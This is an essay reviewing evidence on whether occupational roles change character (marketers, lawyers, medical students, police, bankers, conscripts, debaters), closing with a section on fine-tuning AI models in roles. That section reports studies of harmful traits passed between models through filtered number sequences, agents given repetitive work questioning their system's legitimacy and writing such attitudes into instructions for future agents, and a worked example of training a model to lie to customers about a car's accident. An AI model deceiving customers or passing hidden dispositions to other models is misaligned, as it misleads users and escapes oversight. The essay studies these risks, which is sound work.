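Psychologists measure manipulativeness with a questionnaire on *Machiavellianism*, in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "It is wise to flatter important people." In *Marketing and Machiavellianism* (1984), Shelby Hunt and Lawrence Chonko gave it to more than a thousand American marketing professionals. They found that marketers were no more Machiavellian than other adults, and the more Machiavellian marketers were no more successful than the rest.

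If the marketers answered honestly, this is good evidence against the idea that marketing is full of unusually manipulative people. It is weaker evidence about how marketing changes people. Marketers include analysts who never meet a customer, so an effect on salespeople might not show up in the average. Marketing could also attract unusually straightforward people and make them about as manipulative as everyone else.

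According to *Machiavellianism and Sales Performance*, highly Machiavellian salespeople tend to do better than others in loosely structured sales organisations but worse in tightly structured ones. If people leave jobs they do badly at, a firm that pays by commission and supervises its staff loosely would gradually fill with manipulative people, even if it never taught anyone to manipulate.

It is equally hard to tell from surveys of lawyers how their work has changed them. In *Virtuous Character for the Practice of Law*, Arthur, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2014) surveyed 966 British lawyers and aspiring lawyers, from first-year students to experienced solicitors and barristers. The great majority at every stage gave dutiful answers to ethical dilemmas. But 16% of the experienced solicitors said they would take guidance from senior colleagues about "rounding up" the hours they billed, even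 when this might count as fraud.

The solicitors had nothing to gain by admitting this, so the true figure may be higher. But the figure doesn't show that legal practice lowered their standards. First-year students have never had to bill hours or please a senior partner, and many of them might give the same answer if they had.

### How an average can rise when nobody changes

The main risk in comparing recruits with veterans is mistaking the departure of less cynical people for a change in those who stay. Suppose 100 people join a police force, half scoring 40 on a cynicism scale and half scoring 60. Over the next five years nobody's score changes, but half of the low scorers resign. The average score of those remaining is about 53, up from 50 for the original group.

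| | Officers scoring 40 | Officers scoring 60 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Five years later | 25 | 50 | 53.3 |

The second mean is (25 × 40 + 50 × 60) / 75, or 53.3. A researcher who compared these officers with a new class of recruits, with the same makeup as the original class, would find the officers 3.3 points more cynical on average. That difference is a third of a *standard deviation* (the usual measure of how widely scores spread, here 10 points), and psychologists regularly publish effects of that size.

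If half of the high scorers had left instead, the mean would have fallen to 46.7, and the force would have seemed to become less cynical. So selection alone could produce Niederhoffer's whole curve if idealists resigned in the first decade and cynics retired after it.

Departures can also hide a real change. If half of the high scorers leave and the job makes everyone who remains 3.3 points more cynical, the mean will be 50, the same as on the first day, and a survey would find no change.

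Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each remaining person's score with that person's earlier score. In the table, the 75 remaining officers already had a mean of 53.3 on their first day, so their average change is zero. Cohort studies make this comparison, but they also lose participants, some of whom stop answering questionnaires even if they stay in the job.

### Medical students' empathy

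Medical schools have run many cohort studies, perhaps because their students are easy to follow up. In *The Devil Is in the Third Year* (2009), Hojat, Vergare and colleagues followed 456 students at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia from their first day to graduation. The students rated their agreement with the Jefferson scale's 20 statements about empathy in patient care, for a total score between 20 and 140. Scores hardly changed for two years, fell by the end of the third, when the students were working with patients, and stayed down until graduation. Becker and Geer, by contrast, had seen idealism return by graduation in Kansas.

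The researchers could track individual scores over time for only the 121 students who identified themselves on all five questionnaires. These students' scores fell in much the same way as everyone else's, so the fall is unlikely to have come from different students answering in different years.

A year later, *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Colliver, Conlee and colleagues, 2010) re-examined 11 studies from 2000 to 2008. The study above came out too late to be included. Researchers usually add up a student's ratings, so a small change on each item becomes a large change in the total. Colliver and colleagues converted the totals back into average ratings. The changes ranged from a rise of 0.1 points to a fall of 0.5, with an average fall of about 0.2, on scales with five, seven or nine points. On this reading, students who had agreed with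 the statements in their first year still more or less agreed with them in their last.

A fall of 0.2 points per item on the 20-item Jefferson scale is modest but not negligible. It lowers the total score by 4 points, and the standard deviation of students' totals is about 12. A fall of that size would take an average student to about the 37th percentile of the original class.

Their objection about missing students is stronger. Four of the 11 studies reported response rates for each year, and these fell by an average of about 26 percentage points from the first year of training to the last. The true decline in empathy may have been larger than reported if the students who stopped replying were burned out, or smaller if they were empathic people who saw no point in giving the same answers again.

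Spatoula, Panagopoulou and Montgomery later pooled the results of 12 studies with 4,906 participants in a *meta-analysis*. Overall, empathy scores changed by 0.49 standard deviations over medical school, which is a moderate change. The change was 0.83 in studies using the Jefferson scale but only 0.10 in studies using other scales, and they could not distinguish the 0.10 from no change.

The wording of the Jefferson scale may explain the difference, because its questions are about students' attitudes to empathy in patient care. A student who comes to doubt that empathy does much for pneumonia will score lower, though he may feel just as sorry for patients who have it. His lower score would reflect a changed, and perhaps mistaken, belief about medicine rather than a loss of concern.

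A study that tested the same students with several measures supports this explanation. UChicago News' *Study challenges perception that empathy erodes during medical school* reports that their scores did not improve on the Jefferson scale but did on another empathy questionnaire. The students also became more sensitive to facial expressions of pain, and quicker and more accurate at recognising other people's emotions.

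Reviews have found falls in medical students' empathy less consistently over time. *Why might medical student empathy change throughout medical school?* reports that a 2011 review found a fall in 10 of 11 studies. In a 2020 review of 30 studies, 14 found a fall, 4 found a rise, 6 found no change and 6 were ambiguous. Some of the falls are also very small. *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?* (Keshtkar, Ward and colleagues, 2024) compared students at different stages of the course at Leicester and found that those who had begun clinical training scored 1.82 points lower on the Jefferson Scale of Empathy.

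Recent cohort studies disagree about how empathy changes during medical school. Scores rose at Lausanne, in *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?*, and at the University of Navarra in Spain. The Navarra study, *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training* (Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues, 2025), followed a class that took a new course on empathy and professionalism. *The integrated curriculum and student empathy* found no overall fall at an American school where students see patients from early on. But *Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among Chinese medical students* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported a steep decline at Fudan University in Shanghai.

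| Study | Students | Period | Jefferson scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hojat and colleagues | 456 | First day to graduation | Fell in the third year and stayed down |
| *The integrated curriculum and student empathy* | 493 | Five tests over the programme | Higher or no different at the end |
| *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?* | 336 | Second to fifth year | Rose by 2.9 points |
| Díez and colleagues | 90 who took the first and last tests | Six years | Rose by 7.2 points |
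| *Trajectories of medical students' empathy nowadays* | 1,667, with up to four tests each | Six-year course | Rose until the fourth year, then levelled off |
| Li and colleagues | 104 | Five years | Fell by 11.6 points, adjusting for age |

The Fudan figure is nearly a whole standard deviation, but it compares first-year and fifth-year students of the same age. Students get older during medical school, and the model also estimates that older students score higher. For a student who was 19 in the first year and 23 in the fifth, the model subtracts 11.6 points for the years of study and adds 12.3 for age, so it predicts almost no change. For a student who was still 22 in the fifth year, it predicts a fall of about 6 points.

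Medical school might still have harmed the Fudan students by stopping their empathy from growing as they matured. Researchers would have to follow students of other subjects over the same years to find out. The sample is also weak, because 106 of the 210 students with usable answers replied only once and the researchers had to exclude them.

The Fudan study is more useful on spillover. Its students also answered the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which asks about empathy in ordinary life and doesn't mention patients. Those scores stayed level for all five years. If medical training damaged these students' attitudes to patients, there is no sign that it also reduced their empathy in the rest of their lives.

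Elsewhere the general questionnaire has given mixed but mostly reassuring results. Scores rose at Navarra. At Cambridge, *Stability of empathy among undergraduate medical students* (Quince, Parker and colleagues, 2011) found some decline in emotional empathy, but only among men, and no decline in the ability to take another person's perspective. In *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?*, students became a little better at taking other people's perspectives and a little less prone to distress at their troubles, while their concern for others did not change significantly.

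### Law students' values

Law school seems to change students quickly. Sheldon and Krieger (2004), in *Does Legal Education Have Undermining Effects on Law Students?*, found that new law students were happier than a comparison group of undergraduates, but their well-being fell sharply by the end of the first year. They also became less interested in the work for its own sake. Students whose well-being fell more tended to start caring less about community service and more about their appearance.

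The most interested students earned the highest grades. Students with high grades then moved away from public service and towards better-paid legal careers, so the school was in effect directing its most interested students to jobs that had less to do with their interest.

These students were happy when they started, which counts against the idea that law simply attracts miserable or status-conscious people. But part of the later fall in their happiness may have been a return to normal, since people who have just got into law school are likely to be unusually cheerful in their first week.

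A second study by Sheldon and Krieger, *Understanding the Negative Effects of Legal Education on Law Students* (2007), followed students at two law schools for three years. Well-being declined at both schools, but less among students who thought their teachers listened to them and gave them some choice. This suggests that how the schools treated students was partly responsible for the decline.

These findings don't confirm what Wasserstrom and Postema feared. First-year students haven't yet cross-examined an honest witness or helped a landlord evict anyone, so the duties of advocacy can't have changed them. And a student who now prefers a large salary to legal aid work has become less idealistic, but not necessarily callous or manipulative.

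### German conscripts

The best evidence that a role can change someone's general personality comes from soldiers. Until 2011, young German men could do civilian service instead of military service, often in a hospital or a home for the elderly. In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012), Joshua Jackson and colleagues used a study that had tested more than a thousand of these men while they were still at school and again over the following years. They looked at *agreeableness*, a broad trait covering warmth, trust and willingness to cooperate.

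The young men who later chose the army were already less agreeable at school than those who didn't. After training, they were less agreeable than the comparison group by more than their earlier scores explained. This extra difference was modest and was still there five years later, when the men had gone on to university or ordinary jobs.

This study meets several requirements that others miss: scores from before the role began, a comparison group of the same age, and a questionnaire about people's lives in general. It also tested the men long after they had left the barracks, so the result can't be a manner they put on for the job.

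The cause is still uncertain because the men chose their service. Someone whose outlook was already getting tougher at eighteen might have picked the army for that reason and kept changing in the same direction. The gap could also be partly due to the comparison group's work in care homes, if a year of feeding and washing old people makes young men kinder. Low agreeableness is also not a vice in itself. It includes being blunt and hard to persuade, which can be useful when friends are about to make a bad decision.

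### Police recruits followed over time

Cohort studies of the police are harder to find, although the police are a common example of professional deformation. In the most recent, from Denmark, Wåhlin-Jacobsen and Mikkelsen (2021) asked whether students become more cynical as they finish their training and start work, which is the view in most international research on the police. Their follow-up analyses in *Udviklingen af kynisme fra politistuderende til betjent* ("The development of cynicism from police student to officer") indicated that high emotional demands, violence and threats may make officers more cynical towards citizens. Researchers who look for patterns after seeing their main results are more likely to find some by chance, so another study would need to test this finding.

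The idea fits Skolnick's account, in which officers learn to be wary because their work is dangerous. If the idea is right, "police work" is too broad a description of the cause. An officer who spends three years on late shifts outside nightclubs does a different job from one who investigates tax fraud, and an average across the whole force would not show how either job affects officers.

Researchers have generally tested each profession for the trait it is known for, so it is hard to say which profession changes people most. They ask police officers about cynicism, doctors about empathy and marketers about manipulation. Hardly anybody has asked doctors whether they think most people are dishonest, or followed police officers over time to see whether they lose sympathy for the injured.

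Law students change within a year, before they have practised law, while medical students' attitudes to patients worsen in some schools and improve in others. On questionnaires about life in general, medical students mostly hold steady or improve, but German conscripts scored as less agreeable than their contemporaries. One possible reason for this difference is that medical schools keep telling students they ought to care, even when they encourage detachment. Another is that conscripts lived in barracks with their comrades and had less private life in which to stay the same.

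### What people report and what they do

Almost all of these studies rely on self-reports. Colliver and colleagues doubted that self-reports measure empathy well, because doctors are poor judges of their own knowledge and skills, and empathy is harder to judge than either. They also suggested that a student's rating might fall because she feels unready for new responsibilities, or guilty about having little compassion for a smoker with lung disease, though a patient might not notice any difference in how she treats him.

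Observers and medical students often disagree about how empathic the students are. *The impact of empathy on medical students*, a review, describes a study by Ogle and colleagues that tested students in simulated consultations. Observers rated the more competent students as more empathic, but those students did not rate their own empathy any higher.

Earlier research at Navarra found a similar mismatch. Actors playing patients rated a class that had taken the new course as more empathic than the class before it, but the two classes rated themselves about the same. Self-ratings that fail to show an improvement could presumably also fail to show a decline, so stable scores are only weak evidence that empathy has held steady.

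Tests of ability avoid self-flattery. At Lausanne, students watched 42 short video clips of actors and tried to identify which of 14 emotions each one showed. Their scores rose over the course, although some students took the test up to four times and may have improved with practice. But a person can recognise fear in a face without being troubled by it. A doctor needs to recognise emotions to comfort a patient, but a dishonest salesman can use the same skill to tell when a customer is about to give in.

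## Experiments that put people into a role

Researchers can't randomly assign people to a thirty-year career as a prosecutor, but they can randomly assign them to play one for half an hour. They can also take people who already have an occupation and remind a random half of them of it before a test. Much of the laboratory work on police officers and doctors instead compares them with people outside the profession, which leaves selection as a possible explanation for any difference, as in a survey.

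### Coming to believe your own case

*Self-persuasion* means coming to believe a position because someone has assigned you to argue for it. A cynical advocate argues for a position without believing it. Suppose a defence lawyer does his partisan duty by confusing a truthful neighbour about her glasses. If he still thinks she is right, he is a cynical advocate. If he begins to think she saw somebody else, he has persuaded himself. He is now sincere, but he will give his client worse advice about whether to plead guilty, probably without knowing why.

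Lawyers are supposed to be able to argue a case without coming to believe it. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, tested this in ten experiments with about 3,100 people. In the first, participants read about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for embezzling $1.5 million. Half learned that he had stolen the money, and the other half learned that hackers had altered the records to make a gift to a children's hospital look like theft. A random draw then assigned each participant to prosecute or defend him in a computer game, and the five best players on each side won $10 each. Defenders had to "disprove" evidence by hitting the space bar whenever the word "GUILTY" appeared under his photograph.

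The participants also judged whether things Harrison had once done, such as carrying an old woman's groceries or stealing an unlocked bike, came from his "true self". Defenders attributed 77% of the good acts and 33% of the bad ones to it, while prosecutors attributed 48% of the good acts and 69% of the bad ones. Having a stake in one side seems to have been enough to produce this difference. Everyone knew for certain whether Harrison had taken the money, so the two sides weren't guessing at missing evidence, and hitting a space bar gave them no reason to think well of him.

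Another of the experiments measured how participants treated another player. Participants expected to make an advertisement for or against a player called dm88 in an election game, with $5 at stake in the vote. Before they made it, the researchers gave them a supposedly unrelated task in which they could give dm88 up to five cents for each honest quiz answer and take away up to five cents for each instance of cheating. On average, those who were going to campaign for dm88 gave 4.1 cents for honesty and took away 3.0 for cheating, while those who were going to campaign against dm88 gave 3.6 and took away 4.2. Some of this difference may have been ordinary resentment, since the second group were also competing with dm88 for the money.

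The last two experiments used 200 professional lawyers each. Melnikoff (2020) explains in *Reporting Summary* that a survey company found them through public employment records. The lawyers imagined being hired by either a chemical company or the former employee it was suing over trade secrets. Although they never argued the case, those on the employee's side thought better of his true self than those on the company's side did. In the second of these experiments, the lawyers could win $200 by correctly guessing whether he had stolen the secrets, and the gap between the two sides was then about two-fifths smaller.

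Lawyers need to predict what courts will do, and being assigned a side can bias their predictions. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument in class, and within 40 minutes their predictions favoured that side. Reminding them that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy made no difference. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Glöckner and Engel found that people who had played prosecutor or defence counsel still made biased predictions after they had given up the role.

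### Debaters who change sides every round

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. It studied competitive debaters because they have more at stake and more practice than law students in a classroom exercise, and because tournaments already assign their sides at random. The debaters learned the motion and their side 15 minutes before speaking and could not look anything up. They answered questions just before the debate and again an hour later, when it was over.

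In one debate, the motion was to regret that the European Union had introduced freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, the zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. A high estimate favoured the side arguing for the motion. The researchers paid debaters for accuracy, so a debater who skewed her estimate towards her own side could expect to lose money.

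After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides' factual beliefs differed by 7 percentage points in the direction that suited each. Debaters also rated their side of the motion about 6 points more likely to win most of the other debates in that round than their opponents did, which confidence in their own speaking can't explain. After they had heard the other side's best arguments for an hour, the gaps were about 5 and 8 points, and neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The debaters had listened, since they could now list more arguments for the other side than before.

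For the third measure, debaters chose how to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The two sides' choices hardly differed before the debate and differed only slightly after it. Fifteen minutes of preparation changed debaters' factual beliefs much more than it changed how they divided the money.

The average effect in the debates was about a fifth of the average in the earlier laboratory experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues compared it with. In one of those experiments, by Babcock and colleagues in 1995, pairs of people negotiated over an invented lawsuit. Pairs who learned their sides before reading the case file disagreed about a fair settlement by about $26,000 more than pairs who learned them afterwards. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2019, the effect was about half as large, though still substantial.

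The timing in Babcock's experiment helps to explain how self-persuasion works. Both kinds of pair read the same file and had the same reason to want a good settlement, but someone who already knows her side reads the file as an advocate would, noticing what will be useful. The debaters had likewise spent their preparation finding more arguments for their own side, and didn't allow enough for this when they judged who was right. This is a fairly innocent mistake, similar to the detective's in treating the answers he hears at work as a fair sample of what people say.

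Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs as the others, but just as much in their confidence that their side would win elsewhere. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. The judges at the online tournaments predicted that the debaters would persuade themselves, and they predicted the size of the effect on confidence almost exactly. So people in debating know about the bias and still have it. The bias may also help them win, since debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side scored higher.

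Debaters come to think better of whatever they have to defend, which is in a way the opposite of becoming cynical. These shifts shouldn't add up to much over a career, since a debater who argues against free movement on Saturday may argue for it next month. A prosecutor, though, argues for conviction every time. If each case made her think slightly worse of the defendant's true self, as playing the prosecutor did with Harrison, she might end up thinking worse of defendants in general. Nobody has tested this. The experiments above all measured beliefs about a particular case or person, not about people in general.

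### Investigators who see more guilt

Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, showed videos of eight suspects denying a crime, four guilty and four innocent, to 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario and to 40 students, half of whom had been trained in interrogation. Participants with more training and experience were more likely to say that a suspect was lying. The investigators were more confident than the students but no more accurate, which is evidence against the idea that experience makes detectives suspicious by teaching them to recognise liars.

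This could mean that investigators expect lies or that they expect guilt, because a guilty man who denies his crime is lying. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, used confessions to separate the two, since an investigator who expects lies should doubt a confession and one who expects guilt should believe it. They filmed Massachusetts prison inmates confessing to the crimes that had put them there, and then inventing a confession to another inmate's crime. They played ten confessions, half of them false, to 57 investigators and 61 students, some on video and some on audiotape.

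| | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| True confessions they believed | 62.9% | 63.8% |
| False confessions they believed | 46.1% | 67.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

Investigators were much too ready to believe false confessions. This looks more like a settled low opinion of suspects than an expectation that people lie. Investigators with more years of service believed more of the false confessions (a correlation of 0.37), as did those with training in detecting deception (0.27), though older officers may have joined with different views or learned different methods.

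It was reasonable for the investigators to lean towards believing the confessions, because most confessions they hear at work are probably true, and in this experiment they knew only that some were true and some false. So the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 new investigators and 21 students, and told them beforehand that exactly half of the confessions were true. These investigators judged 51.5% of the confessions to be true, compared with 65.4% in the first experiment, and the difference between them and the students was small enough to be due to chance.

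This is close to showing the suspicious detective how often people lie to him at home. The investigators accepted the new figure and adjusted, as someone with a false belief would, though a determined cynic might not have. Even with the corrected rate, they were right only 48.5% of the time, which is about chance, and they remained more confident than the students.

Real investigations provide more evidence than a few minutes of tape, such as fingerprints or a suspect's telephone records. Still, Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, pooled 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no better than other people at detecting lies. Blair (2006), in *From the Field*, found that small changes to the content of police training can alter the bias, which suggests that some of it comes from the training rather than from years of being lied to.

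### Suspicion that stays with police matters

Testing whether police officers are also suspicious outside work requires situations unrelated to crime. For *Examining police officers' response bias in judging veracity*, Masip and Herrero (2017) wrote ten short stories in which someone denies wrongdoing. Half involved police matters, such as an arson or a murder, and half involved private matters, such as a party or a cancelled holiday. Each story contained one piece of evidence that the person was lying and one that the person was honest. The readers were 77 Spanish undergraduates, 108 new officers and 102 officers with an average of 22 years in the job.

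In the police stories, the undergraduates thought the person was lying 32% of the time, the new officers 40% and the veterans 36%. Together, the officers were more suspicious than the students, though they still believed the person more often than not. In the private stories, the three groups didn't differ reliably.

After twenty-two years of police work, these officers were apparently no more likely than students to think that someone was lying about a party, which counts against the idea that detectives carry their suspicion into private life. The new officers, half of whom had been in the job for less than a year, were at least as suspicious about police matters as the veterans, so officers either develop this suspicion early or already have it when they join.

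A 2016 study by the same research group was less reassuring. Experienced officers scored higher than new ones on a questionnaire about how much they distrust what people tell them in general, but the two groups scored alike on distrust in police situations. We would expect this pattern if suspicion starts at work and slowly spreads. The officers in the 2017 study differed in age by about fifteen years, and neither study followed anyone over time. A written story about strangers also lacks the cue that might set off a detective's habit at home, such as his daughter's pause before she answers.

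### Bankers reminded of the bank

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tried to separate the effect of a job from the kind of person who takes it. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks. A random half answered questions about their work, such as which bank employed them and for how long, and the other half about their leisure. Then everyone tossed a coin out of sight and reported the results, and they could make up to $200 by lying.

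The researchers could detect lying this way in a group but not in any individual, since anyone can be lucky. Luck evens out over many people. If 100 people each toss a fair coin ten times, with a 50% chance of winning each toss, they should report about 500 wins in total. A total of 600 would be nearly impossible unless some of them had lied.

The bankers who had been thinking about their leisure were honest on average, while those who had been thinking about the bank were significantly less honest. Being reminded of work had no such effect on 133 people in other industries.

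Cohn and colleagues explicitly rejected the conclusion that bankers are crooks. The group that thought about their hobbies worked in the same banks and behaved honestly. If years in banking had given them a general readiness to cheat, it should have shown in this group too, with $200 at stake. As evidence about character, the experiment therefore counts against spillover. It fits MacIntyre's executives much better, because people's standards seem to change with the role they have in mind.

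It's also uncertain what the reminder did. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argued that the bankers' behaviour after the reminder could be read as meeting the professional requirements of banking rather than as a loss of honesty. Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* mentions an earlier study by the Zurich group in which prison inmates also cheated more, in a coin-tossing game, after a reminder of their criminal past.

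Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the banking experiment with two commercial banks and did not find the same result. According to Inverse, an online magazine, the samples were 148 employees in the Middle East and 620 in Asia. Some people may have cheated after thinking about banking, but there was no significant dishonesty in the groups as a whole.

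The second sample was about three times as large as the original, so the new study is hard to dismiss as too small, but its banks may have been unrepresentative. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that the researchers approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two took part. The Zurich economists replied that banks with a record of misconduct were probably the least willing to let researchers in. Van Maanen had similar trouble getting access to police departments. The reminder effect may exist in some banks and not in others, which would make it an effect of particular employers rather than of the occupation.

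### Doctors watching needles

The experiments on callousness are weaker, because no one has assigned people at random to become doctors. Cheng and colleagues (*Expertise Modulates the Perception of Pain in Others*, 2007) scanned the brains of physicians who practised acupuncture and of people who didn't, while both groups watched needles or cotton buds touching parts of the body. In the people without experience, regions that respond to a person's own pain were more active during the needle scenes than the cotton bud scenes. The physicians showed no such response, but regions associated with controlling emotion were more active in them.

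Decety, Yang and Cheng (2010), in *Physicians Down-Regulate Their Pain Empathy Response*, used scalp electrodes to time brain activity more precisely. Other people's brain signals differed between needles and cotton buds within a fraction of a second, but physicians' did not. This suggests that physicians' reactions differ almost from the start, rather than being ordinary reactions that they then suppress.

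People who flinch at needles may avoid medicine, so the physicians could have been different before their training. The acupuncturists also knew more about needles than the comparison group and rated them as less painful. If they were right that needles don't hurt much, their brain responses were accurate.

Even a real loss of response might be just the detachment the work requires. To show that an acupuncturist had become callous, researchers would have to see how she responds to a friend in a kind of pain she doesn't treat, and a brain scanner can't record that.

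### The Stanford prison

The most famous experiment on roles is also one of the least reliable. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo divided a group of young men at random into guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, and Zimbardo stopped the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. He concluded that the situation had made ordinary people cruel.

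Thibault Le Texier studied the archives and interviewed participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. In one recording, the student who acted as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Guards thought they were helping to run the experiment, so some of the cruelty may have been an effort to give the researchers what they wanted.

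In a study filmed for the BBC in 2001, the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam also assigned men at random to be guards and prisoners, but let the guards decide how to run the prison. The prisoners overthrew the guards, who were uncomfortable with their power and never agreed on how to use it, so being assigned the role evidently isn't enough to make someone brutal.

The guards in the Stanford study were coached, so it can't show that a role changes behavior by itself, but most jobs also come with coaching. The bill collectors Hochschild studied had a boss who pressed them to be angrier, much as the warden pressed the guard. Neither prison study can show whether a man who has been a harsh guard for a week is any harsher back at home.

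### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured only short-term effects. Spamann's students had held their side for 40 minutes, and the bankers took the coin test straight after the reminder. The longest follow-up among the advocacy experiments was at the online debating tournaments, where Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the same facts again on the second day. About 80% of the bias in factual beliefs remained, although the debaters had argued at least one unrelated motion since. The researchers could not contact them after the tournament.

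One day's figure can't settle what happens over years, but it does help to show how a temporary effect could look permanent. Suppose that a day's work makes a prosecutor 5 percentage points readier to think that defendants are lying, and that 80% of any such shift survives until the next day. If she works every day, the shifts pile up until each day's loss equals each day's gain, which happens at

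5 / (1 − 0.8) = 25 percentage points.

Anyone who tested the prosecutor after work would find a large and stable bias. But if she stopped prosecuting, only 25 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 3 points, would be left after ten days. She would have a strong occupational bias without the lasting disposition that a vice requires. If a small part of the bias from each shift never faded, however, a large permanent bias could build up over thirty years of work. An experiment that ended on the second day would give the same result in both cases.

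Researchers tested the German conscripts, by contrast, years after they had left the army, but the conscripts had chosen their service. A study could combine random assignment with later testing by assigning trainee lawyers at random to six months of prosecution or six months of defence, then testing them a year after they had moved on to other work. The test would ask about people who have never been involved in a court case.

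## Why training an AI in a role might or might not change its character

Researchers can train one copy of an AI model to sell cars and another to answer gardening questions, then ask both for help with a letter to a landlord. The copies start out identical, so selection can't explain a later difference between them. Bogardus could only imagine such a comparison between people in different occupations, because people can't be copied.

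The question arises only when a model is trained in a role. If a car dealer uses a system prompt to have a model play a salesperson called Rick, the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training, stay the same however many cars it sells. If the dealer instead trains the model on transcripts of Rick's best calls, the weights change. The model may then have changed only in how it sells cars, or its default persona may have changed too.

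Prompted roles seem to have a fairly shallow effect on a model. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared two characters that ran on the same model, one sceptical and the other warm and earnest. Their main recommendations were much the same, though the sceptic added some contingency plans. This is only one pair, but the paper also cites research in which models drifted back towards their default persona during long conversations.

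### A career and a training run

A human salesperson learns on the job, but a model usually gets all its practice in training, because its weights stay fixed while customers talk to it. In ordinary fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce what another seller said, which is closer to the imitation that worried Plato than to the real dealings that Aristotle had in mind. Reinforcement learning is closer to what Aristotle described, since the model makes its own attempts at a sale.

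Police recruits in Union City learned from colleagues to lie low. A model in training has no colleagues, but developers can train it on text that another model wrote. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment with a model that earlier training had made broadly harmful. The researchers had it generate sequences of numbers, removed any with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. This could make the second model harmful too, whereas people don't become cynical from reading numbers that a cynical colleague wrote.

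Models don't get tired, and each conversation normally starts afresh. Still, *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* found something that looks like resentment in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Agents given grinding, repetitive work became more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in, and they passed these attitudes on when the researchers asked them to write instructions for future agents. Hall, one of the researchers, suspects that the agents are role-playing. According to the online magazine Futurism, he thinks the conditions push an agent into the persona of someone with a very unpleasant job.

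It is uncertain whether a model has a self-image like the claims handler's pride in being hard to fool, but Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, takes the possibility seriously. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its training to produce, warns that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. For example, if Claude were trained to always recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, it might generalise to being an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". The rule is well meant, and many employers have one like it. Merton's officials also started from sensible rules. However, the passage states Anthropic's present understanding, not an experimental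 result.

A detective who questions his guests like suspects may gradually stop after he retires. A model trained to sell doesn't return to its earlier weights when it stops doing sales work, but the company can restore them if it kept a copy.

Models also differ from people in scale. A callous doctor harms her own patients, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same fault. Askell and colleagues note that this can make a model's errors harder to correct.

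Several of the human mechanisms have no evident counterpart in AI training. Plato blamed the court speakers' warped souls on fear, and Skolnick traced police suspicion to danger. Others have pointed to exhaustion, sympathy that fades because the job gives it no outlet, and the wish to think well of oneself after a day of refusing claims. A model faces no danger and doesn't have to justify the day's work to itself afterward. But it has learned from a great deal of text by and about people who do, and this may be enough for it to reproduce the same changes in character.

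### What a lie reveals about the liar

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), explains how that could happen. To predict how a story about a jealous colleague continues, a model has to represent what such a person wants and would do next, so it learns to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, who answers users. The researchers treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant, and predict that training will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

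In an example training transcript, a customer asks whether a used car has ever been in an accident. The records show that it has, but the salesperson replies that it has never had a scratch. An honest assistant would almost never say this. Someone who lies only to make a sale might, and so might someone who lies whenever it is useful. The table gives each of these three characters an invented starting probability and updates it using Bayes' theorem.

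| Character | Chance of telling this lie | Before training | After one pitch | After two pitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant | 0.1% | 95% | 3.7% | Under 0.1% |
| Lies only to make a sale | 50% | 4% | 77.1% | 80% |
| Lies whenever it is useful | 50% | 1% | 19.3% | 20% |

Two pitches have almost ruled out the honest assistant and raised the chance of a general liar from 1% to 20%, although every example was about cars. Further pitches won't change the four-to-one ratio between the two liars, because both were equally likely to tell each lie and sales transcripts don't show how a salesperson behaves at home. The ratio comes from the model's original training text, so if novels and internet forums portray car dealers as dishonest in every part of life, the trained model could turn out worse than real car dealers do.

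Actual training moves in much smaller steps, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to treat it strictly as this kind of updating, but the calculation still illustrates what they expect to matter. A dealer may want the model to keep his lowest price secret. If training teaches the model to say "I don't know" when it does know, Marks and colleagues would expect its character to become more willing to lie. The dealer could protect the price equally well by having it trained to say "I can't discuss that", which is true.

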